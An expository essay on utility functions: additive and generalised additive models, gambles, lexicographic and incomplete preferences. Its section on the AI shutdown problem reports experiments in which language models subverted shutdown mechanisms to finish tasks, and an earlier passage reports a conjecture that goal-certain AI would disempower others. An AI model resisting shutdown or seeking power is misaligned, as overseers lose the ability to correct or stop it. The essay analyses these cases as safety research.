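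1. Large and dark is better than small and bright.
2. Small and average is better than medium and dark.
3. Medium and bright is better than large and average.

If utility were additive, the three better flats would have a higher combined total than the three worse ones. But each group contains one large, one medium and one small flat, and one bright, one average and one dark flat, so the totals would be equal. No additive utility function can therefore represent this ranking. A function that gives each flat its own number can, such as 9 for the best, 8 for the next and so on, but it needs nine numbers instead of six.

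Such conflicts are hard to spot in a larger table, but a computer can find them by treating each preference as an inequality between sums and checking whether any numbers satisfy all the inequalities at once.

### A garden and a dog

Suppose the renter also considers whether a flat has a garden and whether the landlord allows dogs. She wants a garden only if she can have a dog, and a dog only if she has a garden. Having both adds 10 to a flat's utility, and either alone adds nothing. An additive function would have to give the garden 0 and permission for a dog 0, so it would also give the pair 0. Independence fails because she prefers a flat with a garden to one without when both flats allow dogs, but is indifferent when neither does.

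She can keep the additive form for the other features and give the garden and the dog a joint table with four entries. 24 numbers then cover all 625 × 4 = 2,500 possible flats. She could also replace both features with one, "a garden where I can keep a dog", and go back to addition. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame nearly all failures of independence on badly chosen features. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates independence if the features are the main course and the wine, but adding a feature for how well they match would explain her choices.

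The groups of features in a partly additive function may also overlap. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who prefers a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, and wants black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one. One table for make and body colour plus another for body colour and seat colour can represent these preferences. Peter Fishburn worked out when such functions exist, and the underlying condition is called generalised additive independence, or GAI.

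The entries in overlapping tables mean little on their own, because adding 5 to every red car in the first table and subtracting 5 from every red car in the second leaves each car's utility unchanged. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes this as utility that can "flow" between tables through the features they share. Gonzales and Perny, in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, prevent this by choosing a reference outcome and requiring certain entries involving its levels to be 0. Someone must also find out which features interact. Herin and colleagues say that earlier methods mostly took the groups of interacting features as known or limited each group to a few features, and they propose a way to learn the groups from examples without limiting their size.

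### What the total leaves out

Using the renter's table, compare these two flats:

- Flat A costs 1,000, has 30 m² and dim light, and is 20 minutes from work. Its utility is 40 + 0 + 4 + 18 = 62.
- Flat B costs 1,300, has 70 m² and fair light, and is 30 minutes from work. Its utility is 10 + 30 + 7 + 15 = 62.

The flats have little in common, but they belong to the same level set, which is the set of all outcomes with the same utility. They are interchangeable for the purpose of choosing. Every total is a whole number from 0 to 100, so with 625 flats and only 101 possible totals, at least seven flats must share a total.

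Nobody can tell from the number 62 whether a flat is cheap and small or expensive and large, or from totals of 68 and 62 why the renter prefers one flat to the other. This matters when her circumstances change. If she starts working from home and no longer cares about the commute, A's utility falls to 44 and B's to 47, so she prefers B. She can work this out from the table, but if she had kept only the totals, she would have to assess both flats again.

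Like any ordinal utility, the totals also don't show how strongly she prefers one flat to another. The separate entries show more, because they record what she would trade. The step from 30 to 40 m² is worth 12 points, or 120 in rent. But treating 12 points as the same strength of preference everywhere requires further assumptions. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some published applications justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning these assumptions.

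### What choices between gambles add

If the renter also has preferences between gambles, and those preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, her choices fix the ratios between differences in utility. She can find the utilities using what Braziunas and Boutilier call the standard gamble, a comparison from the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If the best possible flat has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, flat A has utility 0.80 when she is indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best flat and a 20% chance of the worst. Suppose the same test gives 0.85 for flat C, which has 68 points.

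The gap between A and C is then 0.05, and the gap between C and the best flat is 0.15, three times as large. This ratio stays the same if she changes the scale's unit or zero point. It also determines what risk she should accept. Suppose she can have C for certain, or turn it down for a chance of the best flat, with A to fall back on. She should turn C down only if that chance is better than one in four, because 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85, the utility of C.

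Her points would have given a different answer. On that scale C is 6 above A and 32 below the best flat, so a 6/38 chance of the best flat, about 16%, would be enough. Both scales rank the flats in the same order, but only the scale from the gambles predicts which risks she will take. As Bacchus and Grove point out, though, such a utility function also reflects the agent's attitude to risk, so its ratios don't measure strength of preference alone.

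Adding up features is harder to justify when gambles are involved. In Bacchus and Grove's example, being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. If only the order matters, an additive function that assigns 2 to health and 1 to wealth is enough. But suppose the agent must choose between two lotteries. The first gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, so its expected utility is 2. The second gives a 1/2 chance of both health and wealth and a 1/2 chance of neither, so its expected utility is 2.5. Each lottery offers a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, so an additive function would have to value them equally. The agent prefers the second because having both health and wealth is worth more to her than the sum of their separate values.

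### Leaving out the noise

All these methods assume that the description of a flat includes everything the renter cares about. Suppose it leaves out noise. On Monday she chooses a flat on a quiet street over flat B. On Tuesday she chooses B over a flat that is above a bar but has the same rent, size, commute and light as the quiet one. Because the quiet and noisy flats have the same description, she appears to prefer one flat to B and also B to that flat, which no utility function can represent. Including noise in the description removes the contradiction, because she then ranks the quiet flat first, B second and the noisy flat third. Adding noise at five levels raises the number of possible flats from 625 to 3,125, but an additive function needs only five more numbers.

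In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are not circular if he thinks that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but unobjectionable when the alternative is Rome, because "at home" and "at home as a coward" are then different outcomes.

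There must be a limit on redescribing outcomes to make choices consistent, or no choices would ever count as inconsistent. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks, for example, that it is irrational to care whether an outcome is one you could have kept earlier for free. Under this rule, we have to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about before we can test whether choices are consistent. Few people would object to counting noise, but they are more likely to disagree about regret or a broken promise.

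### Several goals in one number

Some people doubt that one number can represent several goals, however detailed the description. Phil Price argued in a blog post that a buyer can consider a phone's speed, cost and battery life, but has to combine them on one scale of preference to pick a favourite. One reader replied that the buyer needs only three comparisons to prefer phone A to B, C and D, and that her preferences among B, C and D could be circular. The reader is right about that menu. But if A sells out, the buyer with circular preferences has no best phone left, whereas a ranking would give her a best option on every finite menu.

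A ranking can also emerge without anyone assigning numbers. Bouyssou and Pirlot retell the case of a consultant choosing an office. After he has ruled out the others, two remain:

| | Clients nearby | Services | Size in square feet | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office b | 80% | B | 700 | $1,700 |
| Office d | 85% | A | 950 | $1,900 |

He would accept services at level B instead of A for a $100 reduction, so office d is as good to him as a version with B services at $1,800. He would pay $250 more for another 250 square feet, so office b is as good as a version with 950 square feet at $1,950. The two versions have the same services and size, but the version of d is cheaper and closer to his clients, so he prefers d. If he can make such trade-offs between any two offices, and they are consistent, he already has a complete and transitive ranking. With finitely many offices, a utility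 function for that ranking must exist.

Trade-offs that seem sensible one at a time may not be consistent. Gustafsson describes an academic who cares about prestige and salary. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige matters more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the prestige. If she starts with the full professorship, a dean can charge her $20 to swap to the assistant professorship, $20 to swap to the associate one, and $20 to return to the full one, which leaves her with the same job and $60 less.

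She might foresee this and stop, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to let her keep the full professorship, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. She knows she would accept the last offer, so refusing the associate post would leave her with the assistant post, which she likes less. She would therefore accept the associate post. Because she would rather pay a little and stay a full professor than become an associate, she pays at the start, even though she could have kept the professorship for free by refusing every offer.

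Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some goals allow no acceptable set of consistent trade-offs. His argument comes from population ethics, which asks how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies certain plausible principles together. One of his simpler theorems has four principles, and the welfare levels here are only for illustration.

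1. Some population in which everyone has very high welfare, say 100, is at least as good as any population in which everyone's welfare is barely positive, say 3 or less.
2. Raising everyone in that population to 101 and adding new people at welfare 1 doesn't make things worse.
3. If the number of new people is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone in the enlarged population to have welfare 2.
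4. It is better still if everyone in it has welfare 3.

The last three principles imply that the enormous population at welfare 3 is better than the original one at welfare 100, but the first implies that it is not. No utility function can satisfy all of these principles, because it would have to give the enormous population a higher number than the original and also a number no higher.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision-support software or autonomous weapons, should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He argues that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the result is still a complete ranking. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because a rate that seems right for today's population might give the average almost no influence if new technology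 allowed a much larger population.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open. In a circle like this one, at least two must be open, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Alternatively, the system can spread its confidence over several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The conflict remains, but Eckersley thinks that such a system would at least not sacrifice the same goal every time. He also conjectures that powerful AI systems with certain and open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain goals will do so only to agents that threaten a wide range of objectives.

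The theorem doesn't rule out representing several goals with one number. The ranking of populations by total welfare is complete and transitive, and it violates only the first of the four principles. Some philosophers accept that violation. Eckersley replies that building it into a system would be irresponsible while people disagree so widely about which principle to give up. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone has complete and acceptable trade-offs between populations, as the consultant has between offices. Someone who finds every complete ranking unacceptable may leave some populations unranked, and the argument that consistent trade-offs already amount to a ranking doesn't apply to her.

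## Safety first, then money: an ordering no real-valued function represents

The renter could say how much extra rent a larger flat was worth to her, but some agents refuse all such trades. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by safety and considers money only to break ties. Each outcome is a pair (s, m), where s is safety, m is money, and both can be any number from 0 to 1. The agent prefers (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 1) because it is safer. She prefers (0.5, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.2) because they are equally safe and the first brings more money.

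Decision theorists call this a lexicographic preference, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, gives the example of Chinese college applicants, who first rank universities and then choose a major.

The agent can compare any two outcomes, so her ranking is complete. It is also transitive. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then safety never rises from x to y to z. If safety falls at either step, x is safer than z. If it stays the same, x has at least as much money as z. Her only best outcome is (1, 1), and no two different outcomes tie, but no utility function represents her preferences.

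Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises the finance writers Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function.

### Why there is no utility function

Suppose that some utility function u did represent the agent's preferences.

1. At each safety level s, she prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0), so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0). Each safety level therefore has its own interval of utilities, from u(s, 0) to u(s, 1).
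2. These intervals cannot overlap. If t is safer than s, she prefers (t, 0) to (s, 1), so the interval for t starts above the end of the interval for s.
3. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. So every interval contains a rational number, and we can pick one for each safety level. Different levels get different rationals, because their intervals don't overlap.
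4. The rationals are *countable*, which means that a single list (first, second, third and so on) can include them all. If each safety level has its own rational, the safety levels must be countable too.
5. But no list includes every number from 0 to 1, as Georg Cantor showed. Given any list of such numbers in decimal form, write a new number whose nth digit is 5, or 6 if the nth number on the list already has a 5 there. The new number differs from every number on the list. The safety levels are therefore uncountable, which is a contradiction.

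The proof uses only two amounts of money, 0 and 1, so an agent who cares first about safety, and then only about whether she has a coin, has no utility function either.

These intervals can't all fit on the real line. Suppose that u(0, 0) is 0 and u(1, 1) is 1, so that every utility lies between 0 and 1. At most ten separate intervals can have a length of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have a length of 1/100 or more, and so on. So only countably many intervals can have positive length. If a function never ranks a less safe outcome above a safer one, it must therefore give every amount of money the same utility at all but countably many safety levels.

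An agent can therefore have a best outcome or a utility function without having the other. This agent has a unique best outcome but no utility function, and the reverse is true of the owner of the ever-better wine. If the outcomes at safety level 1 were removed, this agent would have no best outcome either.

She can still choose without a utility function. On any finite menu, she finds the safest options and takes the one with the most money. The same procedure works on any compact menu.

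### When a utility function does exist

If safety s comes in whole-number levels and money m is at least 0 but less than 1, the utility function s + m represents the same kind of preference. For example, (2, 0.99) has utility 2.99 and (3, 0) has utility 3. Money can never make up for a lower level of safety because it is always less than 1. If m could equal 1, (2, 1) would tie with (3, 0).

Amounts of money, however large, can all be mapped into the gap between two consecutive whole numbers. Zheng uses the function arctan(m)/π, which rises with the amount of money m but always stays between −1/2 and 1/2.

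| Safety levels | Amounts of money | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| whole numbers | from 0 up to but not including 1 | s + m |
| whole numbers | all real numbers | s + arctan(m)/π |
| rational numbers from 0 to 1 | all numbers from 0 to 1 | exists, by stacking intervals |
| all numbers from 0 to 1 | only 0 and 1 | none |

The third line shows that gaps between safety levels are not essential, since there is always another rational between any two. List the rational levels in any order, such as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on. Reserve an interval of length 1/2 for the first level on the list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The lengths add up to 1, so the intervals fit between 0 and 1 when we stack them in order of safety. Money then moves an outcome through the lower half of its level's interval. With this list, (0, m) has utility m/4 and (1, m) has utility 3/4 + m/8.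 (Zheng's printed formula adds up the lengths for levels earlier on the list, but it should add up the lengths for levels with less safety.)

Zheng proves that lexicographic preferences over several features, each with infinitely many possible values, have a utility function exactly when every feature except the last has only countably many values. A utility function therefore still exists if safety is measured to a fixed number of decimal places. It fails to exist only if the agent distinguishes uncountably many levels of safety and still cares about money at each one.

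For complete and transitive preferences, a utility function exists exactly when there is a *countable order-dense subset*. This is a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever the agent prefers x to y, some outcome d in the set is at least as good as y and no better than x. The condition is usually named after Gérard Debreu, who also gave the lexicographic example in 1954. For someone who cares only about money, the amounts that are rational numbers form such a set.

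Given such a set, we can build a utility function by assigning the first milestone a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. An outcome's utility is the sum of the weights it earns. It earns a milestone's weight once if it is at least as good as that milestone, and again if it is strictly better. If the agent prefers x to y, the milestone between them adds more to x's total than to y's, and no milestone adds more to y's than to x's, so x has the higher total.

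The agent who puts safety first has no such set. Only outcomes at safety level s lie between (s, 0) and (s, 1), so she would need a milestone at every level, and there are uncountably many levels.

Debreu's condition holds if preferences over the square of outcomes are continuous, which means that small enough changes in an outcome cannot reverse a strict preference. Hers are not continuous, because she prefers (0.5 + 1/n, 0) to (0.5, 1) however large n is, but as n grows, these outcomes approach (0.5, 0), which she ranks below (0.5, 1).

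*Continuous Multi-Utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) reports the economist John Chipman's view that the countability condition has no intuitive economic appeal and that utility is really a list of numbers that we compare in order.

### Replacing the single real number

On Chipman's view, the agent's utility is the list (s, m). The agent compares two lists by their first numbers, and by their second numbers only if the first are equal. This represents her preferences exactly and shows whether safety or money decided each comparison.

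The lists (s, m) and (s, m + 5s) represent the same preferences, because she compares second numbers only when s is the same. So when two outcomes differ in safety, the difference between their second numbers gives no information about her preferences. According to Varma, some complete and transitive preferences cannot be represented by lists of real numbers, even lists with a first, second, third entry and so on without end. Chipman's lists contain only zeros and ones, but they can continue after infinitely many entries, and they can represent any complete and transitive preferences.

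We can represent this ordering with a single number for each outcome if we allow numbers other than the reals. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, uses the utility function s + εm, where ε is a positive *infinitesimal*, a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. The outcome (0.6, 0) has utility 0.6, and (0.5, 1) has utility 0.5 + ε. The difference, 0.1 − ε, is positive, so the safer outcome has the higher utility. When safety is equal, the outcome with more money has the higher utility. A third feature c could have the even smaller weight ε².

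These numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so the agent can add and average them. But her preferences don't determine which infinitesimal to use, and Rizza shows that there are uncountably many choices. A bounded set of such numbers may also have no supremum, or smallest upper bound. For example, the infinitesimals are all below 1 but have no supremum. If b is a positive infinitesimal, 2b is a larger one, so b isn't an upper bound. If b is positive but not infinitesimal, b/2 is a smaller upper bound.

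Another approach replaces numbers with yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Of two outcomes, the agent prefers the one that gets a "yes" on the first question where their answers differ. Ten questions can rank 1,024 outcomes, because ten answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. A list of pairwise preferences over the same outcomes would need 523,776 entries.

For the agent who puts safety first, the questions could be "Is safety at least r?" for every rational r from 0 to 1, followed by "Is money at least r?" for every such r. If two outcomes differ in safety, their answers to some question about safety differ. If they don't, she must go through infinitely many questions about safety before she reaches the first one about money. She could rearrange the questions into a list in which each has only finitely many before it, but no such list would produce her ranking. If one did, writing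 each outcome's answers as the decimal digits of a number, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", would give a utility function, and her ranking has none.

### Any sum of money for any gain in safety

Suppose the agent faces gambles in which each outcome is either safe or a disaster and also brings some amount of money. If she applies the same priority to gambles, she compares their probabilities of safety first and their expected amounts of money second. Suppose one plan is safe with probability 0.999999 and pays 10 billion dollars, while another is safe with probability 0.9999991 and pays nothing. She takes the second plan, giving up 10 billion dollars to reduce the risk of disaster by one in ten million. She would also give up any larger sum for any smaller reduction.

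Like the pessimist who judges a lottery by its worst prize, the agent who puts safety before money violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity condition. She prefers being safe with nothing to a gamble between disaster and being safe with a dollar, however small the chance of disaster.

If there are only two levels of safety, the agent does have an ordinal utility function, but its expected value ranks some gambles wrongly. Suppose money is at least 0 and below 1, and a safe outcome gets a bonus of 1,000,000. Being safe for certain with no money has utility 1,000,000. A gamble that pays 0.9 either way, with a one in ten million chance of disaster, has expected utility 999,999.9 + 0.9 = 1,000,000.8. A maximiser of this function would accept the gamble, but the agent would refuse it. With a larger bonus, they would still disagree about gambles with a small enough risk of disaster.

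*Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) shows that, even without continuity, a ranking of lotteries can be represented by a list of expected utilities compared in order, provided the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies a strong form of the independence condition. The list may be infinite, but the agent's preferences here need only two entries.

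One objection is that her preferences would be disastrous to live by. If staying at home is very slightly safer than crossing the road, she won't cross it to collect a million dollars. Two plans rarely have exactly the same probability of safety, so money would hardly ever influence her, and she would behave almost exactly like someone who cares only about safety.

Defenders of such preferences reply that continuity is a technical assumption rather than a demand of reason. McCarthy and colleagues note that writers often present it as a way to simplify the mathematics. They cite a common example in which a comfortable person can gain a dollar by accepting some chance of being tortured to death. Many people think she may rationally refuse, however small the chance. McCarthy and colleagues also argue that the intuition behind continuity is unreliable, because slightly different versions of continuity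 together rule out incomplete preferences, which many philosophers consider reasonable.

The torture example is less convincing than it looks. People drive across town to save a few dollars, although driving carries a small risk of a painful death. Someone who refuses the gamble in the example may be imagining a risk much larger than those she accepts every day.

Still, the reply answers the charge that the agent is inconsistent. Her preferences are complete and transitive, they satisfy independence, and she knows what she is giving up. The reply doesn't address the objection that her priorities are bad. Anyone defending them would have to explain why even a one-in-a-trillion change in risk should outweigh everything else.

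If she ignores very small differences in risk by treating probabilities of safety as equal whenever they differ by less than one in a million, this equality is not transitive, because many small differences can add up to a large one. Rounding every probability down to six decimal places avoids this problem, but then a rise from 0.9999989 to 0.9999991 outweighs any sum of money, while a rise from 0.9999991 to 0.9999999, four times as large, makes no difference.

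### Strict priority for a shutdown command

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that some AI systems should have lexicographic preferences. Utilities are *Archimedean* when enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. The utilities s + εm are not Archimedean, because no number of copies of ε adds up to 0.1.

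Their argument concerns the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise does its work well. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

In their model, a human tells a robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot then chooses whether to shut down and how to carry out its task. They require that it never block a shutdown the human wants and never cause one the human doesn't want. They also require its preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutting down, so its utility is the sum of a value for the task and a value for being on or off.

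Suppose that tasks are worth between 0 and 10. If the human says "shut down", being off must be worth over 10 more than being on, or the robot might block the shutdown to get a better task result. If the human says "stay on", being on must be worth over 10 more than being off. No fixed pair of values meets both requirements. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the values depend on the instruction, so that the robot gets a bonus for obeying. A bonus of 11 is enough:

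| | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Human says "stay on" | task value + 11 | task value |
| Human says "shut down" | task value | task value + 11 |

The bonus can be too small when there are several tasks. If blocking a shutdown lets the robot complete three tasks worth 10 each, it gains 30, which exceeds the bonus. For k tasks the bonus must be more than 10k, so no finite bonus is enough if the number of tasks has no limit. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 9, and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

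Their solution is a list of two numbers: the first is 1 if the robot obeys the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. Obeying and achieving nothing gives (1, 0), which ranks above the (0, 10,000,000) for disobeying and completing a million tasks. Among obedient acts, the robot prefers those with a higher total task value. They prove that this list gives the same ranking as a sufficiently large finite bonus when task values are limited, and that it meets all their requirements for any number of tasks.

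Benavoli and colleagues call non-Archimedean utilities necessary, but their argument doesn't establish this for choices between certain outcomes. Obedience has only two levels, so a real-valued utility function exists even if the total value of the tasks, T, has no upper limit. If T is never negative, one such function is T/(1 + T), plus 1 if the robot obeys. It ranks every obedient act above every disobedient one, and ranks acts within each group by T. However, it gives up the assumption that each further task adds the same amount of utility, which matters when the robot chooses between gambles. The case for non-Archimedean utilities therefore depends on keeping that assumption, or on giving obedience strict priority under uncertainty as well.

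They also consider how a robot could acquire these preferences. If it learned from human choices without a record of the instructions, it would come to prefer whichever of "on" and "off" people chose more often, and would try to bring that about regardless of the instruction. They suggest building in the priority for obedience and letting the robot learn only the values of tasks. They leave how to implement this in a real system for future work.

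Strict priority is harder to apply to rules such as "do not kill". Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put this rule above all its tasks might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider a shutdown command easier because its meaning is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

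But in their model the robot's choice determines with certainty whether it shuts down, whereas real shutdown mechanisms can fail. Suppose checking a cable would raise the probability that a future shutdown command works by one in a billion. If the robot gives that probability strict priority, it will check the cable before doing any other work, and then look for other ways to raise the probability.

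## No preference without equal value: two holidays and a row of coffee cups

The agent who puts safety before money can compare any two outcomes, but many people can't. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley describes a person choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. The two pleasures are so different that she thinks neither holiday is better, but she doesn't think they are equally good either. Adding $50 of spending money improves the scuba holiday, yet she still has no preference between it and the safari.

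No utility function represents these preferences.

1. She prefers neither holiday to the other, so both would need the same utility, say 10.
2. She prefers the scuba holiday with $50 to the scuba holiday alone, so it would need a higher utility, say 11.
3. Since 11 is more than 10, she would have to prefer the scuba holiday with $50 to the safari, and she doesn't.

Other numbers fail in the same way. The agent who puts safety first lacks a utility function only if there are uncountably many levels of safety, but here three outcomes are enough to rule one out.

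The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this reasoning the small improvement argument. Her example in *Hard Choices* is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and judge that neither tastes better. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, and your judgment stays the same. If the sorbet and the original pie had been equally tasty, the improved pie would have been tastier than the sorbet, so they were not equally tasty. Any improvement the agent cares about would break a true tie, like the one between two equally good worlds.

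Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier to distinguish preference from indifference. She adds that the improvement must be in the respect being compared. A test of whether two desserts are equally tasty can involve adding whipped cream to one of them, but not putting a dollar bill under its plate.

Some people try to keep using a utility function by treating indecision as indifference. In an online discussion, *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, someone asks how to compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. One reply suggests that a person who can't decide should count as indifferent between them. The questioner answers that this conflicts with transitivity, because if two options are equally good, anything better than one must also be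 better than the other. The safari, if it were as good as the scuba holiday, would have to be worse than the scuba holiday with $50.

Another suggestion in the discussion is to give the agent two buttons, one for each world, and define the world she prefers as the one whose button she presses. She then has a preference between any two worlds, but her preferences may be circular. She presses "scuba with $50" over "scuba", but she might also press "scuba" over "safari" and "safari" over "scuba with $50". No utility function represents those choices either.

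### Ignorance, incomparability and parity

Perhaps she has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is, because one holiday would suit her much better and she can't tell which. This explains why she can't say which is better, but not why the $50 makes no difference to her choice. Suppose the safari is worth 10 to her, the scuba holiday is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16, and $50 is worth 1. The $50 raises the expected utility of the scuba holiday from 10 to 11, so she should prefer it to the safari. Ignorance removes this preference only if she has no definite probabilities for the two possibilities. Bradley includes such imprecise beliefs among the sources of incomplete preferences.

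Chang objects to the appeal to ignorance because people have authority over some of these judgements. You have all the information you need to judge what tastes better to you now. You may misjudge slightly, but you can add more cream until the improvement is larger than any such error. She makes the same point about choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, where you judge which is more painful to you.

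Chang argues that people can still be certain enough to act on choices where they lack this authority, just as someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights that she doesn't go back to check. This argument is less convincing for the holidays than for the desserts, because someone who has never dived or seen a lion could easily be wrong about how much she would enjoy either.

Another explanation is that the holidays are incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them at all. Philosophers use a different term, incommensurability, for values that have no common unit. Incommensurable values can still be ranked. In Chang's example, no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a life, but the achievement plainly adds more. Incomparability is a greater obstacle to a utility function that only orders outcomes, because such a function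 needs no common unit but does need every pair of outcomes to be ranked.

Chang rejects incomparability too. She assumes that people can choose rationally between careers or places to live, and doubts that they could do so if the options could not be compared. She proposes that the options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

Parity and incomparability have the same effect on the utility function. In both cases, neither holiday is at least as good as the other, so the relation ≽ is incomplete. Bradley therefore ignores the difference between them, which matters more for how a rational person should choose.

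### A maximal option need not be best

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. His rule for such cases relies on the difference between a best option and a maximal one. A best option is at least as good as every other option on the menu, while an option is maximal if no other is strictly preferred to it. Suppose the safari is also available with $50, and she has no preference between the two holidays with money.

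| Menu | Best options | Maximal options |
|---|---|---|
| scuba, scuba + $50 | scuba + $50 | scuba + $50 |
| scuba, safari | none | both |
| scuba + $50, safari | none | both |
| scuba, safari, scuba + $50, safari + $50 | none | scuba + $50, safari + $50 |

Every best option is maximal, and when preferences are complete, every maximal option is best. When preferences are incomplete, a menu can have maximal options but no best one. If her strict preferences contain no circles, every finite menu has a maximal option. She can start with any option and keep moving to a better one, and because she never returns to an option she has left, she must eventually reach one with nothing better on the menu. The ever-better wine has no maximal option because there is always a better one.

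Sen's rule is to take a maximal option. He illustrates it with another reading of Buridan's ass, in which the ass can't rank the two haystacks. Neither haystack is best, but both are maximal, and starving is worse than either. Sen says that "only an ass will wait for optimization", in a passage quoted in Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond*.

Jitendranath thinks Sen's rule is wrong. He calls a choice *hard* when no option is rationally justified, and gives the example of Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp. A guard tells her that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. She can't rank the two outcomes, so both are maximal, and the rule implies that she would be justified in choosing either, which Jitendranath finds hard to believe.

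He also gives a more formal argument, which relies on a principle about adding an option to a menu. If the agent has a justified choice from the original menu, and also has one between the new option and each option she could justifiably have taken before, then she has a justified choice from the enlarged menu.

1. Two options can't each be strictly better than the other, so every pair contains a maximal option. By Sen's rule, every pair offers a justified choice.
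2. A menu with a single option offers a justified choice too.
3. Any finite menu can grow from a single option by adding the others one at a time. By the principle, each addition leaves her with a justified choice.
4. So no finite menu presents a hard choice. Anyone who thinks that hard choices exist must reject the principle or Sen's rule, and Jitendranath rejects the rule.

The principle matters only if some preferences are circular. Without circles, every finite menu has a maximal option, so Sen's rule alone implies there are no hard choices in Jitendranath's sense. The dispute therefore depends on cases like Sophie's. But her choice would be no easier if the two outcomes were exactly equally bad, and Jitendranath accepts that any best option is justified, even when several tie. Her choice seems to be terrible because both outcomes are so bad, rather than because they lack a ranking.

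Jitendranath replies to the story of the ass that the danger of starving is a reason to rank the haystacks as equally good, in which case both are best. But that danger is a reason to eat from one of the haystacks, and doesn't show how they compare. If they were equally good, adding a handful of oats to one would make the ass prefer it. An ass that can't rank the haystacks may still be unable to rank them after the oats are added, and should still eat.

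His argument is stronger when more information can still be gathered. He imagines a doctor who can't rank prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 against not prescribing it while trials are still running. The doctor shouldn't treat the two as equally good and stop there, because further inquiry may show which is better. Sen can agree, though a patient who is ill today may need a decision before the trials end.

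### Several utility functions that must agree

One number per outcome can't represent incomplete preferences exactly, but several numbers can. The traveller might have two utility functions, one that favours diving and one that favours wildlife:

| | Scuba | Scuba + $50 | Safari | Safari + $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Second function | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

An option is at least as good as another if both functions give it at least as high a number, and strictly better if at least one of them also gives it a higher number. The scuba holiday with $50 is better than the one without, because it scores higher on both functions. One function gives a higher number to the scuba holiday with $50 and the other gives a higher number to the safari, so she has no preference between those two.

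The functions also show how much extra money would make her prefer the scuba holiday. If each extra $50 adds 1 to both scores, the scuba holiday with $250 scores 15 and 9, and the safari still scores higher on the second function. With $300, the scuba holiday scores 16 and 10, which is at least as high as the safari on both functions and higher on one, so she prefers it.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a general theorem of this kind for lotteries in 2004. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, states their result that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in a set. Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, explain that the preferences need not be complete, but they must be transitive and satisfy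 independence and a form of continuity. The set of functions may be infinite even if there are only finitely many prizes.

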